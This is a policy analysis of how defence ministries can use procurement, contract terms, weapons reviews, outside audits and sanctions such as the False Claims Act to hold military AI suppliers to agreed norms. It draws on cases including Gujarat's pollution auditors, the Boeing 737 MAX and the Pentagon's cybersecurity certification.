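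| | Price | Performance | Assurance | Total at 40/50/10 | Total at 35/45/20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bidder A | 90 | 85 | 40 | 82.5 | 77.75 |
| Bidder B | 80 | 82 | 90 | 82.0 | 82.9 |

When assurance carries 10 per cent of the marks, A wins by half a point despite its poor assurance score. If the ministry raises that share to 20 per cent, B wins by more than five points with the same bid. If price and performance keep their original ratio of 4 to 5, B overtakes A when assurance reaches about 10.9 per cent. Bidders therefore learn very little from a ministry's promise to "take assurance into account" unless it also states the percentage.

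Under the second set of weights, A would need another 5.15 points to tie. A perfect price score would add only 3.5, but raising its assurance score from 40 to 66 would be enough. The ministry wants A to respond this way, provided that the higher score comes from testing its software and not just from a better-written bid.

Weights matter most when the bids are otherwise close. If A had scored 97 for performance, it would have won even with 20 per cent of the marks on assurance. More testing would barely have improved its chance of winning (w in the supplier's inequality in the previous section), so A would have had no commercial reason to do it.

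A threshold prevents that. If the ministry demands at least 60 for assurance, A is disqualified under either set of weights. But a supplier that has reached 60 then gains nothing by improving to 90, and a threshold of 95 would leave the ministry with no bidder and a strong temptation to waive the rule. Thresholds suit features that a system either has or lacks, such as a log or an off switch, while points are better for matters of degree, such as the range of conditions in which the supplier has tested. A ministry can use both in the same tender.

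### Terms that last through updates

A winning bid describes one version of the software. Purchasing rules were designed for products that change slowly, such as the F-35 fighter, which the US Air Force conceived in the mid-1990s and first received in 2011. Representatives of the American defence technology companies Palantir and Anduril told a British parliamentary committee that AI firms measure their product timelines in weeks or months. If a ministry tests the software only once, at delivery, it may soon be relying on test results for a version it no longer uses.

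The contract can require repeat testing, such as a short, fixed set of tests after every update and the full programme after bigger changes. A measurable trigger, such as any retraining of the model or a fall of more than two points on the ministry's own test footage, is safer than a term that applies to "significant" changes, which would let the supplier decide what qualifies.

A change-request term requires the supplier to ask before altering the system. The White House's June memorandum, *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026), orders something similar by requiring government approval for material changes. The requirement is meant to keep suppliers from interfering with operations, but it could also give testers time to examine a new version. That time may be short, because the Pentagon also wants new models in service within 30 days of their public release.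 A six-week test programme would either delay deployment or have to be shortened.

An audit right lets the buyer, or someone it appoints, inspect a supplier's logs, test records and documentation. The Declaration calls for documentation that defence staff can audit, but staff can inspect a company's files only if the contract allows it. Companies have a reason to resist such terms because they want to protect commercial secrets.

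These terms bind only the company that signed the contract, which may be a prime contractor whose product uses another company's model. A flow-down clause requires the prime contractor to pass its duties on to subcontractors. The US General Services Administration, which buys for civilian agencies, introduced such a clause for large language models on 19 October 2026. According to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, it covers subcontractors that design, develop, deploy or run the AI on government data. The prime contractor must notify the government of a material violation within 72 hours and show compliance partly through subcontractors' attestations. The clause is about safeguarding government data, not the use of force, but a defence ministry could use the same method. The method's weakness is that an attestation is only a company's own statement that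 it complies.

Buyers further down the chain may also learn less. Pentagon guidance from October 2026 warns that more information is generally available from companies close to the original developer (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*).

### What ministries do in practice

Goussac and Boulanin examined Ukraine, the United States and Britain, all of which have sped up their purchasing. They concluded that it "remains difficult to establish" how states carry out their commitments within these faster processes.

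Britain's Integrated Procurement Model, adopted in 2024, does not explain how the Ministry of Defence will take its commitments on responsible AI into account. The model allows a maximum of five years for equipment programmes and three for digital ones. By default, a programme fields a minimum version quickly and improves it with experience. Experts do challenge a programme's assumptions at the start, which could bring legal and ethical problems to light.

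In November 2024 Britain's Ministry of Defence issued a directive requiring "ambitious, safe and responsible" practices in every defence project that includes AI, and each command has nominated a senior officer to ensure this. In November 2025 the ministry also launched a pilot, the AI Model Arena, which evaluates models against defence benchmarks for reliability and security as well as performance. Programme managers must meet both the procurement model's deadlines and the directive's requirements, but the procurement model does not specify which takes priority when they conflict.

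American practice is no easier to observe. When DefenseScoop asked whether and how the Pentagon had vetted the four general AI models it contracted for in 2025, the department did not answer fully. Good terms may well exist in contracts that no outsider has read. Until somebody can compare contracts with and without such terms, the case for using procurement to promote agreed norms will rest mainly on logic and on experience in other fields.

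### The American reversal

The United States once planned to turn its AI principles into standard contract language. The Pentagon's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Strategy and Implementation Pathway*, published in June 2022, called for a toolkit for buyers. According to Goussac and Boulanin, the toolkit was to include criteria for evaluating bids, guidance for industry on meeting the principles, and standard contract language. That language was to cover independent testing, performance monitoring, and remedies if the forces could not use a system in line with the principles.

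The Pentagon soon made speed the priority, announcing the Replicator initiative in August 2023 to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. It stressed that its policies on ethical use still applied, but public documents do not explain how thorough reviews would fit into that schedule.

On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered that every contract for AI services include "any lawful use" language within 180 days. This language lets the government use a model for any lawful purpose, even if the supplier's usage policy prohibits it. Defense One took this to mean that AI would have to meet only the legal standard that applies to force in general, not a higher one.

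In the same memo, the Department of War (2026) uses bid scoring to promote its own priorities. It makes delivery of new models within 30 days of release "a primary procurement criterion", and does the same for benchmarks for "model objectivity". It also directs officials to eliminate "blockers" in areas including testing, certification and contracting. A monthly Barrier Removal Board can waive any non-statutory requirement, which on a plain reading would include the Pentagon's own AI principles. Jessica Tillipman, a specialist in procurement law at George Washington University, told WashingtonExec (2026) that the memo mentions no compensating controls for these waivers.

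One contract could include both the 2022 and the 2026 wording. A supplier could agree to any lawful use of its model and still be required to provide the Pentagon with independent tests. The "any lawful use" clause also leaves in place the limits that the Pentagon sets for itself, such as its directive on autonomous weapons. In 2022 purchasing staff had to guard against poorly tested systems, but by 2026 they had to guard against suppliers' restrictions and any step that took time.

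The text of the new clause was not yet public in February, according to Inside Government Contracts' *Pentagon Releases Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026). It is unclear whether the department issued the clause by the July deadline. The Washington Examiner's *Understanding the Pentagon's push to become an 'AI-first fighting force'* reports that the companies in May's classified-network deals agreed to "lawful operational use", so the department had obtained much of the clause's substance by then.

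The Pentagon has serious reasons for this policy. It believes it is in a race and cannot fight with models that are months or years old. Ukraine's experience gives this some support, since an advantage from new software there can vanish within months as the enemy adapts. According to Lopez, Hegseth described slow testing and contracting as "operational risks". Officials also fear that a supplier could withdraw a system mid-operation. Under the June memorandum, agencies must end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, although an agency may grant a waiver for up to a year.

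The Pentagon's other argument is about who has the authority to set limits. *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026) quotes the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, who objects to leaving "the rules and the policies of the United States military" to a single company. The armed forces, unlike a software company, answer to elected leaders through a chain of command. This makes the argument hard to dispute on who should set the limits, but it does not address how strict they should be. A government that sets the limits itself, rather than leaving them to its suppliers, has a greater need for its own tests and reviews, which the January memo makes easier to waive.

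Later in the year the Pentagon wrote a different principle into its contract templates. In July 2025 President Trump had ordered that language models bought by federal agencies be truthful and ideologically neutral. Harper reports that on 20 October 2026 the Pentagon's head of contracting policy sent buyers three templates, one for choosing what a supplier must disclose, one for inviting bids and one for writing the contract. Compliance with the president's order is mandatory, but buyers may adapt the wording to the risk of each purchase. A template for requesting error rates and test records would work the same way. The Pentagon can write principles into its contracts, and its leaders decide which ones to include.

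### What a contract cannot settle

Tillipman (2026), in *Military AI Policy by Contract*, calls the American approach "regulation by contract" and considers it inadequate. Tillipman first objects that the parties to a contract make rules that bind only themselves and that they can amend within days, whereas a legislature debates a statute in public and the statute lasts until the legislature changes it.

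Outsiders may not know what a contract contains. The Pentagon released more than 400 pages about the 2025 deals only after a lawsuit, and many were heavily redacted (Biddle, 2026, *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*). Even the government seemed unsure whether one document, which asked OpenAI for a model with "minimal refusal rates", was the signed version. A government lawyer confirmed that it was, but hours later told the reporter to disregard that (Biddle, 2026, *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*). OpenAI says it had rejected the wording.

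According to Tillipman, safeguards also depend on the type of agreement. An ordinary federal contract comes under the Federal Acquisition Regulation, which supplies default clauses and a framework for disputes. Other Transaction agreements fall outside it. The Pentagon uses them to obtain prototypes quickly, and they suit technology firms that find the standard rules too slow. The parties get only the safeguards and dispute procedures they negotiate, so they can include strict testing terms but don't get them by default. The administration is also cutting back the standard rules, in what it calls their biggest reform in 41 years, so ordinary contracts will depend more on negotiation too. If a model reaches the troops inside a prime contractor's product, the developer's rights may depend on a separate commercial agreement between the two companies.

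Even if a developer secures a clear limit on what the government may do, the government is the first to interpret it, and often the only one at the time. If a contract bans "intentional" surveillance, for instance, the government could argue that it collected information about citizens as a by-product of some other task. Under an ordinary contract, a developer that disagrees normally has to keep working and seek money later, after the disputed use is over. Ending the contract would withdraw the product from every use, good or bad, and in wartime the government may refuse to let the developer do so.

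Technical controls can be more effective because they can block a use as it happens. Tillipman thinks they may, in theory, be the most meaningful protection. But the January memo also calls for models "free from usage policy constraints", which Tillipman reads as covering technical guardrails as well as contract terms. Tillipman concludes that Congress and the courts should answer questions about domestic surveillance, lethal targeting and intelligence oversight.

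Defenders of procurement can reply that contracts are available now, when ministries are already buying AI and states have not yet agreed on a treaty on autonomous weapons. Congressional committee versions of the 2026 defence bill directed the Pentagon to develop AI governance frameworks, according to INSS's *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, but that again leaves the department to write its own rules.

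Contracts are a reasonable way to make suppliers comply with norms but a poor way to make ministries comply. Tillipman's examples mostly concern suppliers that want to restrain the government, whose special powers work against such terms. Goussac and Boulanin are mainly interested in what governments can demand of suppliers. Here the same powers help, because a buyer that can order changes or end the contract is in a strong position to insist on logs and test results. Even these terms last only while the buyer wants them. A statute could set a minimum, such as independent testing before fielding, and leave the details to each contract.

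### Would common criteria spread abroad?

A single ministry's criteria apply only to its own suppliers. If several ministries set the same criteria, suppliers might build every product to meet them, and buyers elsewhere would get compliant products without asking. Some EU product rules have spread this way, a pattern known as the Brussels effect.

Ministries are more likely to get the features they want from a supplier if they agree on one design. In an invented example, a log and a display of the software's uncertainty cost 4 million dollars to develop, and each customer brings in 3 million of profit before that cost. The supplier would turn down a single ministry that demanded these features. It would also turn down four ministries that wanted four different designs, since it would lose a million on each. If the four agreed on one design, the supplier would spend 4 million to earn 12 million.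 It would then probably leave the features in the version it sells elsewhere, because maintaining two versions costs money.

The case for pooling demand is fairly strong, but it is less certain that the required features would spread beyond the group. A supplier can disable a log for a customer who dislikes it, which is much easier than removing the ballast tanks from an oil tanker. Test results also transfer poorly, since software that passed its tests on European roads may fail in a desert. The features would spread more readily than the careful conduct they are meant to support, because the group's contracts cannot make officers in another army read the log.

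Much of a common standard's effect also depends on which countries adopt it. The United States is the world's largest military buyer, and it now rewards fast delivery and products without supplier restrictions. A developer that sells mainly to the US government will design for those criteria first. A standard shared by other countries would also have little effect on those that buy from their own industries, as China largely does.

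Ukraine provides one hint that purchasing criteria can spread across borders. It is outside NATO but reportedly reviews products for its Brave1 defence market against NATO-compatible standards, though few details of the review are public. But Ukraine relies on NATO members for weapons and wants to join the alliance, which gives it a motive to follow their standards that many other buyers lack. Its digital ministry has also ruled out proposing any regulation of AI in the defence sector.

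Goussac and Boulanin find that states are still working out procurement questions separately, without a common vocabulary. They suggest discussing procurement at the REAIM summits, in the US-led AI Partnership for Defense, and at the workshops of states that back the Declaration. Those states could start with a common format for test reports, which would let suppliers use the same evidence in several tenders and save them money even if no other country adopted the format.

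## Testing, legal review and outside audit

A common format for test reports would help buyers only if the reports were accurate. Verification means checking whether a system or an organisation meets a requirement. It largely determines the chance that the buyer discovers missing tests, which is p in the supplier's inequality. How much it raises p depends on who verifies, what they know and who pays them.

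A defence ministry might buy software that finds military vehicles in drone footage. Under self-attestation, the supplier declares that the software meets the ministry's error limit, and nobody else checks. In buyer testing, the ministry's staff run the software on footage the supplier has never seen. In a third-party audit, an organisation other than the ministry or the supplier does this testing. In a weapons review, government lawyers use the evidence from such checks to decide whether the state may lawfully use the software, and under what conditions. A review that relies on the supplier's own figures is therefore not much better than self-attestation.

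Moreira Tomei and colleagues note that companies usually publish the results of outside audits and certification, which gives them a reason to do well. Military test results mostly stay with the defence ministry buying the system, so a supplier gains from a good result only if the ministry uses it to award contracts.

### How a weapons review works

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state to determine whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would break international law "in some or all circumstances". The duty begins while the state is studying or developing the weapon. When governments were drafting the protocol, some proposed an international body to review weapons. The idea won little support, according to the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities*, so each state reviews its own weapons.

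The protocol does not prescribe a review procedure. Buchan (2026) explains in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* that a state may use a standing committee, a temporary one or a single official. Reviewers need to know the relevant international law, including law outside IHL, and to understand test results and technical specifications. In practice, the lawyers work closely with engineers and sometimes with the manufacturer.

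Reviewers first decide whether the system needs a review. A missile needs one, as does a targeting sensor that is a critical part of it. Buchan would exempt software that only maps terrain or helps an aircraft navigate, but would include decision-support software that informs targeting, even if a person makes the final choice. On this reading, Israel should review Lavender, which marks people as suspected militants, and Gospel, which suggests buildings to strike. The United States reviews only weapons and weapon systems, a narrower category that may exclude some targeting software.

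The reviewers then compare the evidence with the law and approve the system, approve it with conditions, or reject it. For AI, Buchan suggests conditions such as defensive use only, use only in stable and predictable surroundings, or direct human control throughout.

A condition on where the software may be used can matter a great deal. Suppose it flags 90 per cent of military vehicles and wrongly flags 5 per cent of civilian ones. At the front, where 500 of 1,000 vehicles are military, it flags 450 military vehicles and 25 civilian ones, so about 5 per cent of its flags are wrong. On a road far behind the lines, where only 20 of 1,000 vehicles are military, it flags 18 military vehicles and 49 civilian ones, so nearly three-quarters of its flags are wrong. A reviewer could reasonably approve the first use and forbid the second, even though the software's error rates are the same in both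 places.

More than 170 states have joined the protocol, but few seem to conduct the legal reviews it requires. Buchan cites a 2019 article that found fewer than 20 countries known to do so. *SIPRI Compendium on Article 36 Reviews* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017) describes the procedures of nine states, all Western, using the governments' own answers to a questionnaire. Other states may conduct reviews without saying so, though Buchan thinks many probably do not meet the obligation. Israel and the United States review new weapons even though they never joined the protocol. US policy requires a legal review of every new or modified weapon, according to the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge*.

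Some of the gap probably reflects limited capacity. SIPRI (2015) warned that reviewing autonomous weapons requires complex tests and significant money and expertise, and recommended that states share information. But states usually classify their reviews or keep them confidential, which makes sharing harder. Buchan notes that this secrecy also leads to uneven rigour and to doubts about whether some reviews happen at all. France has proposed that states at least exchange information on their review procedures, which they could do without revealing anything about a particular weapon.

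### Software that changes after approval

Article 36 applies to "new" weapons, but the protocol does not define the word. A rifle is new only once, but AI developers retrain and update their products, so it is unclear, as Goussac and Boulanin point out, at what stage a version counts as new.

Buchan would require another legal review after a material change. An army that modifies its network defence software so that it can attack the enemy's network would need a new review, but one that makes a drone lighter to save fuel would not. Australia's official guide goes further by extending the review of autonomous weapons across their whole service life. Buchan's test is cheaper and probably easier for a busy ministry to follow, but it works less well for retraining. A retrained model may do the same job as before but confuse different vehicles than the old version did. Lawyers cannot tell whether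 such a change is material until somebody has tested the new version.

The amount of testing needed depends on how rare errors must be. If a version makes no serious mistake in 300 independent trials, testers can be 95 per cent confident that its true rate of such mistakes is below about 1 per cent. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000 trials without a mistake. These results apply only to the version tested, in conditions like those of the trials. Testers may easily be able to replay 3,000 recorded scenes after each monthly update, but they cannot fly 3,000 sorties every month.

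Software can also become less reliable even if nobody changes it. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, describe how performance may fall sharply outside familiar conditions. Repeated tuning can make this worse if the tests always use the same kind of terrain, because developers end up fitting the system to the test. An approval could address part of the problem by listing the terrain, seasons and sensors tested and being valid only for those conditions.

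### An experiment with auditors in Gujarat

All of this depends on honest test results. The best evidence on how to get them comes from a two-year experiment on factory pollution audits in Gujarat, India, which Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran with the state's pollution regulator (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

Since 1996 Gujarat had required highly polluting plants to hire a private auditor, who visited three times a year and sent readings to the regulator. The plant chose and paid the auditor, although the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost roughly 40,000. Many auditors evidently did not take all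 the readings they reported. The regulator considered the reports useless for enforcement and hardly looked at them.

The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly put 233 of them under new rules and left 240 under the old ones. Under the new rules, a plant had to accept an auditor the researchers picked at random. The auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund, enough to cover the work and a small profit. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks of the audit. In the second year, pay also depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

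To check how honest the old system was, the researchers had the same colleges repeat the measurements at some of the plants under the old rules. Auditors had reported 93 per cent of these plants as within the legal limit for soot and dust, but the colleges found 59 per cent over it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were just under the limit, at 75 to 100 per cent of it, compared with 19 per cent of the colleges' readings. Across all pollutants, about 29 per cent of audit readings falsely showed compliance.

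The new rules reduced false reports of compliance by 80 per cent, or 23 percentage points. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at the same time also reported more truthfully under the new ones, so the improvement did not come simply from hiring more honest people. Some false reporting continued. Under the new rules, 39 per cent of soot and dust readings still fell just below the limit, compared with 14 per cent in the repeat measurements.

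About six months after the last audits, average emissions were 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the readings vary) lower at the plants under the new rules, and the dirtiest plants had made most of the cuts. J-PAL, the research network to which the four economists belong, puts the fall at 28 per cent in *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. In 2015 Gujarat adopted random assignment across the state, using software so neither auditors nor the regulator can choose who audits whom.

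The experiment tested the four changes together, so it cannot show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes reinforce one another. For example, a higher fee achieves little if the plant can still bribe the auditor, and repeat visits achieve little if a lenient auditor can expect the plant to rehire it.

Several of these features would suit military AI. A defence ministry could choose the auditor, pay a fixed fee from a central budget and have a second team repeat some of the tests. Repeating a test might be easier than in Gujarat, because a second team can run the same version of the software on the same footage, whereas a factory's smoke changes from day to day. Secrecy is not a major obstacle if both teams have clearance.

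Other conditions in Gujarat are harder to reproduce. The experiment used 42 audit firms in its first year and 34 in its second. A country with only two or three security-cleared laboratories that understand targeting software can hardly assign them at random, and each laboratory will know that it needs to stay on good terms with the few large suppliers. The auditors in Gujarat also measured pollutants against numerical limits with standard instruments, while many AI norms have no agreed measure yet.

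The biggest difference is the regulator. Gujarat's regulator already punished offenders, and had cut off water or power to about a tenth of the plants in the year before the study, so plants had a reason to clean up once the readings became believable. It also did not own the factories, whereas a defence ministry uses the systems it buys. A ministry that wants a system quickly may field it despite an honest report of its faults. The Gujarat design can make suppliers' test results more truthful, but someone outside the ministry would have to see those results to put pressure on the ministry.

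### Who checked the Boeing 737 MAX

In Gujarat, companies paid the auditors who checked them. For the 737 MAX, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) delegated much of the checking to Boeing's own employees. An FAA office supervised their unit, but they still depended on Boeing for their salaries and careers. In its preliminary findings, the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020) said this arrangement created inherent conflicts of interest.

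Both crashes centred on MCAS, flight-control software that could push the aircraft's nose down. The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General (OIG), the FAA's official watchdog, found that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. The FAA's guidance did not deal adequately with new technology in an existing model, and the MAX was a version of an aircraft first certified in 1967. FAA engineers struggled to balance their own certification work with overseeing Boeing's, and the arrangements did not make Boeing's checkers independent enough. The FAA accepted all 14 of the OIG's recommendations, but the OIG still lists two as open, including one to update the rule on changed products.

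Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the 737 MAX's certification had followed the regulations. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, cited this as proof that the system was "fundamentally flawed". It accused Boeing of a lack of transparency and the FAA of regulatory capture.

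There is a reasonable case for delegating some checks to the manufacturer. Its engineers know the aircraft best, and the watchdog acknowledged the FAA's excellent historical safety record, much of it built while companies did some of the checking. Greater independence alone would not have been enough, because an outside inspector who had not been fully informed about MCAS would also have missed the danger. A defence ministry buying AI may likewise have to rely on the supplier's engineers for some tests, but it needs people who can understand the results and who are told of every change that affects safety. It should be especially careful with updates to approved systems, because people tend to check familiar products less closely.

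### From self-attestation to outside assessment

The Pentagon has already moved its cybersecurity rules for contractors away from self-attestation. Since the end of 2017, companies that handle its sensitive but unclassified information have had to meet 110 security requirements, and for years most of them simply declared that they did.

Many defence contractors did not comply with the Pentagon's cybersecurity rules. In 2019 the Pentagon's inspector general examined a small group of contractors and found that several lacked basic protections such as strong passwords and a second login step. In a 2022 survey of 300 contractors by Merrill Research, 87 per cent reported a compliance score below 70, when full compliance is 110. CyberSheath, which paid for the survey, sells help with compliance and stood to gain from poor results. But the contractors scored themselves, which would normally raise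 the scores.

The Pentagon's answer was the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which has three levels according to how sensitive the information is:

| Level | Requirements | Who assesses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 basic ones | The contractor, every year |
| 2 | All 110 | An accredited outside assessor for most contracts, the contractor for some, every three years |
| 3 | The 110 plus 24 more | Government assessors, every three years |

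At each level, a senior company official must confirm compliance every year, and a false statement can lead to a fraud suit. The Pentagon expected about 35 per cent of affected companies to need an outside assessment at Level 2, and more than 60 per cent to need only Level 1.

The contracting rule took effect on 10 November 2025, beginning mainly with self-assessments. Outside assessments start on 10 November 2026 for Level 2 and a year later for Level 3, and the rule covers all relevant contracts from November 2028. The Pentagon published the first version of the programme in early 2020, so the requirement took almost six years to reach contracts, a period in which AI developers would replace their models many times.

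Under CMMC, the contractor also chooses and pays the outside assessor, the arrangement that caused the trouble in Gujarat. Assessors need accreditation and may not assess a company they have recently advised, and government assessors can do their own check, which overrides the first result. But assessors have no fixed fee and face no random repeat checks, so they may still compete by being lenient. The Pentagon could look for the pattern that exposed the Gujarat auditors. A company can pass Level 2 conditionally with 88 points out of 110, so an unusual number of scores just above 88 would be a good reason to send in government assessors.

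Cybersecurity is easier to assess than military AI. An assessor can see whether a company requires a second login step, but the reliability of targeting software depends on where and how an army uses it. Outside assessment of AI would be easiest to start with items that can be checked against a list, such as logs, access controls and records of tests.

### The buyer's own testers

A ministry needs testers of its own or outside ones it can trust. Britain's AI Model Arena, which the Ministry of Defence's AI centre developed with the British company Advai, is one attempt to meet this need by providing a single platform for testing models. Common tests make it harder for a supplier to choose conditions that favour its product. Suppliers may still tune their models to the benchmarks without improving how they perform in the field, so the ministry would have to keep some of the test data secret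 and replace it regularly.

Congress created the Pentagon's Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 to judge independently whether weapons work in realistic conditions. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office's staff cut from 94 people to about half that number and ended its contractor support. He said the office duplicated work done elsewhere and the cuts would save more than $300 million a year. The armed services still run operational tests through their own organisations. But those organisations belong to the services that want the weapons, and there are now fewer people outside the services to question their results. The cuts came as the Pentagon was buying more AI, which is harder to test than most equipment.

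Congress considered reducing the testing duties as well. Gledhill warned in *How Acquisition Reform Could Make Military AI More Expensive and Less Safe* that the defence policy bill for 2026 would roll back tests of whether contractors' promises are technically feasible, along with disclosures about cost. Some lawmakers said the changes would improve efficiency and encourage innovation, and the defence industry broadly supported them. The final Act, signed in December 2025, also required the Pentagon to develop a common framework for assessing AI models. The framework could make tests more consistent, but the test office has half as many people as before to help run them.

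### Can suppliers make a system lawful?

A ministry short of testers may be tempted to leave more of the testing to the supplier. Many states now want military AI to be "lawful by design", meaning that developers should consider IHL from the start. This is sensible because developers choose the training data and set the threshold at which the software classifies something as a target, and an officer may be unable to correct a bad choice later.

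Bruun and Goussac, two SIPRI researchers writing on the ICRC's blog, support the aim but warn that states may come to rely too heavily on industry. They found hardly any mention of IHL on the websites and recruitment pages of companies including Anduril, Palantir, Helsing, Anthropic, BAE Systems and Lockheed Martin. Some companies call themselves responsible or ethical but do not say that this includes complying with IHL. A website is weak evidence of what a company's lawyers know. Bruun and Goussac also accept that companies may hire more experts if governments ask for them. Small start-ups might not be able to afford more experts.

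Their second argument is stronger. No design can guarantee lawful use, because legality depends on the circumstances and the people using the system as well. The vehicle-finding software could have every safeguard its engineers could think of and still be unsuitable for the road behind the lines. The legal duty falls mainly on the state, which cannot hand it to a contractor. Bruun and Goussac therefore also want governments to give suppliers clear guidance and check their claims. Otherwise, a label such as "lawful by design" could become another form of self-attestation, and a misleading one, because suppliers do not control whether the system is used lawfully.

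### When testing costs lives

The most serious objection to these checks is that people may die while they are carried out. Ukraine has used drones to make up for shortages of tanks and artillery. Russian jamming can cut the link between a drone and its pilot, so drones that can complete part of an attack on their own are valuable. Goussac and Boulanin say buyers face a dilemma over whether to wait until a system meets established standards or find new measures that suit AI. Waiting endangers soldiers who lack artillery support and cities under attack that need better air defence.

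Suppose a new system would save two lives a day. Delaying its use for a 30-day test programme would then mean 60 more deaths, so the testing would be worthwhile only if it prevented more than 60. It might do so for software that suggests thousands of targets, where one undetected flaw could repeat many times. It probably would not for a modest improvement to an interceptor that shoots down drones over open country. Nobody knows in advance how many lives a system would save, so the supplier's estimate of the benefit needs testing as much as its estimate of the risk.

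Speed and safety also conflict less than this sum suggests. An untested system may fail the soldiers who depend on it, and Simmons-Edler and colleagues expect AI weapons to underperform in combat, often in unexpected ways, unless armed forces validate them more thoroughly. Some of the delay in military purchasing comes from paperwork and waiting for decisions, and a ministry can reduce both without cutting tests. It can also test a system while the supplier is still developing it.

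Delaying a system mostly endangers the army's own soldiers and the civilians they protect, while a targeting error may kill civilians on the other side. A commander under pressure will therefore tend to see the danger of waiting more clearly than the danger of a mistake. This is a reason to give the decision to an official outside the unit that wants the system, but it doesn't justify making every unit wait for the full test programme. In an emergency, the official could approve a system for a few weeks, for defensive use or in areas with few civilians, while testing continues. The approval should end automatically unless the results are good enough to renew it, since a system is much harder to withdraw once troops rely on it.

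## Fines, liability and loss of business

Tests and audits help a buyer discover that a supplier has broken a rule. The supplier may then face legal sanctions from a court or public authority, as well as other losses. It may have to pay a fine to the state, or damages to someone it has harmed. An agency can debar it, or exclude it from new government contracts, usually for up to three years in the United States. A government can also refuse the licence it needs to export a weapon or the technology behind it.

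| Sanction | Who can start it | What they must show | Does breaking a military AI norm trigger it today? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine | Regulator or prosecutor | The company broke a law that carries a penalty | No, unless the same conduct breaks another law, such as one on fraud |
| Damages | Buyer, injured person or, for fraud, a whistleblower | A broken contract, negligence or a false claim for payment | Only if the norm is in the contract or the failure was also negligent or fraudulent |
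| Debarment | An official of the purchasing agency | A conviction, or good evidence of serious misconduct such as wilful breach of contract | Only through a contract term or a related offence |
| Refusal of an export licence | Licensing authority | Little in the United States, where the authority has wide discretion; in Europe, often a clear risk of serious violations of IHL | Possibly, if the authority chooses to consider it |

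The European Union has some of the heaviest fines for misusing AI, up to 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover. But its AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes (Constantin, 2026, *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*). A developer that sells one model to both hospitals and armies has to follow the Act only for the hospitals.

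Debarment can cost a company far more than a fine, provided the buyer has another supplier. In July 2003 the US Air Force suspended three Boeing units, a temporary form of debarment, because Boeing had obtained thousands of pages of Lockheed Martin's documents while the two companies were competing to launch military satellites. The Air Force also moved seven launches, worth about $1 billion, to Lockheed Martin. The suspension lasted 20 months, with waivers for some launches. In 2006 the two companies combined their launch businesses. After that, a similar suspension would have left the Air Force with almost nobody to launch its largest satellites.

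The Pentagon used another kind of exclusion when it designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk over the company's limits on the use of its AI. *Congress—Not the Pentagon or Anthropic—Should Set Military AI Rules* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes this designation as normally reserved for foreign adversaries.

### False statements as fraud

The False Claims Act is the American law that could most easily impose a financial penalty for breaking an AI norm. Congress passed it in 1863, when suppliers were cheating the Union Army. A company is liable if it knowingly uses a false statement to get money from the government, or causes someone else to do so. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth, so the government does not have to prove that anyone intended to defraud it. The law applies to requests for federal money in general, so it should cover Other Transaction agreements as well as ordinary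 contracts. It can also apply to an AI developer whose false test report leads a prime contractor to submit a false invoice.

Suppose a supplier sells the Pentagon targeting software for $10 million and falsely certifies that it ran the tests required by the contract. If a court finds that the software was worth $4 million less as a result, the supplier owes three times that amount, $12 million, plus a penalty of roughly $14,000 to $29,000 for each false claim. An employee who reports the fraud by suing on the government's behalf receives 15 to 25 per cent of the proceeds if the Justice Department takes over the case, or at least $1.8 million in this example. If the department declines and the employee wins alone, the share is 25 to 30 per cent.

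In the supplier's inequality, the reward raises p, the chance of discovery, because engineers usually know which tests their company skipped. It also raises q, the chance that somebody acts, because an employee can sue even if the purchasing office would rather keep quiet. The government can ask a court to dismiss the suit, but it has to do so openly.

The Justice Department already uses the False Claims Act against defence companies that misstate their cybersecurity. LOGZONE, which provides logistics services to the US Navy, gave itself a perfect compliance score of 110, but government auditors found in 2024 that its true score was negative, according to the National Law Review's *LOGZONE Inc.'s $507,144 FCA Settlement* (2026). The company agreed in June 2026 to pay $507,144. MORSECORP, which paid $4.6 million in 2025, admitted that it had failed to comply for years and had reported an inaccurate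 score, according to Defense and Munitions' *$4.6M warning shot* (2026). A consultant had told the company that its real score was minus 142, but it did not correct its reported score of 104 until it received a subpoena.

Liability survives the sale of a company. In May 2025, Raytheon and Nightwing, which had bought Raytheon's cybersecurity and intelligence services business, agreed to pay $8.4 million over a whistleblower's allegations. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) advises buyers to look for such claims before a purchase. Investors may also have to pay. Aero Turbine and its private-equity owner paid a $1.75 million settlement in 2025 (Mondaq). In September 2026, Honeywell Aerospace agreed to pay just over $2 million.

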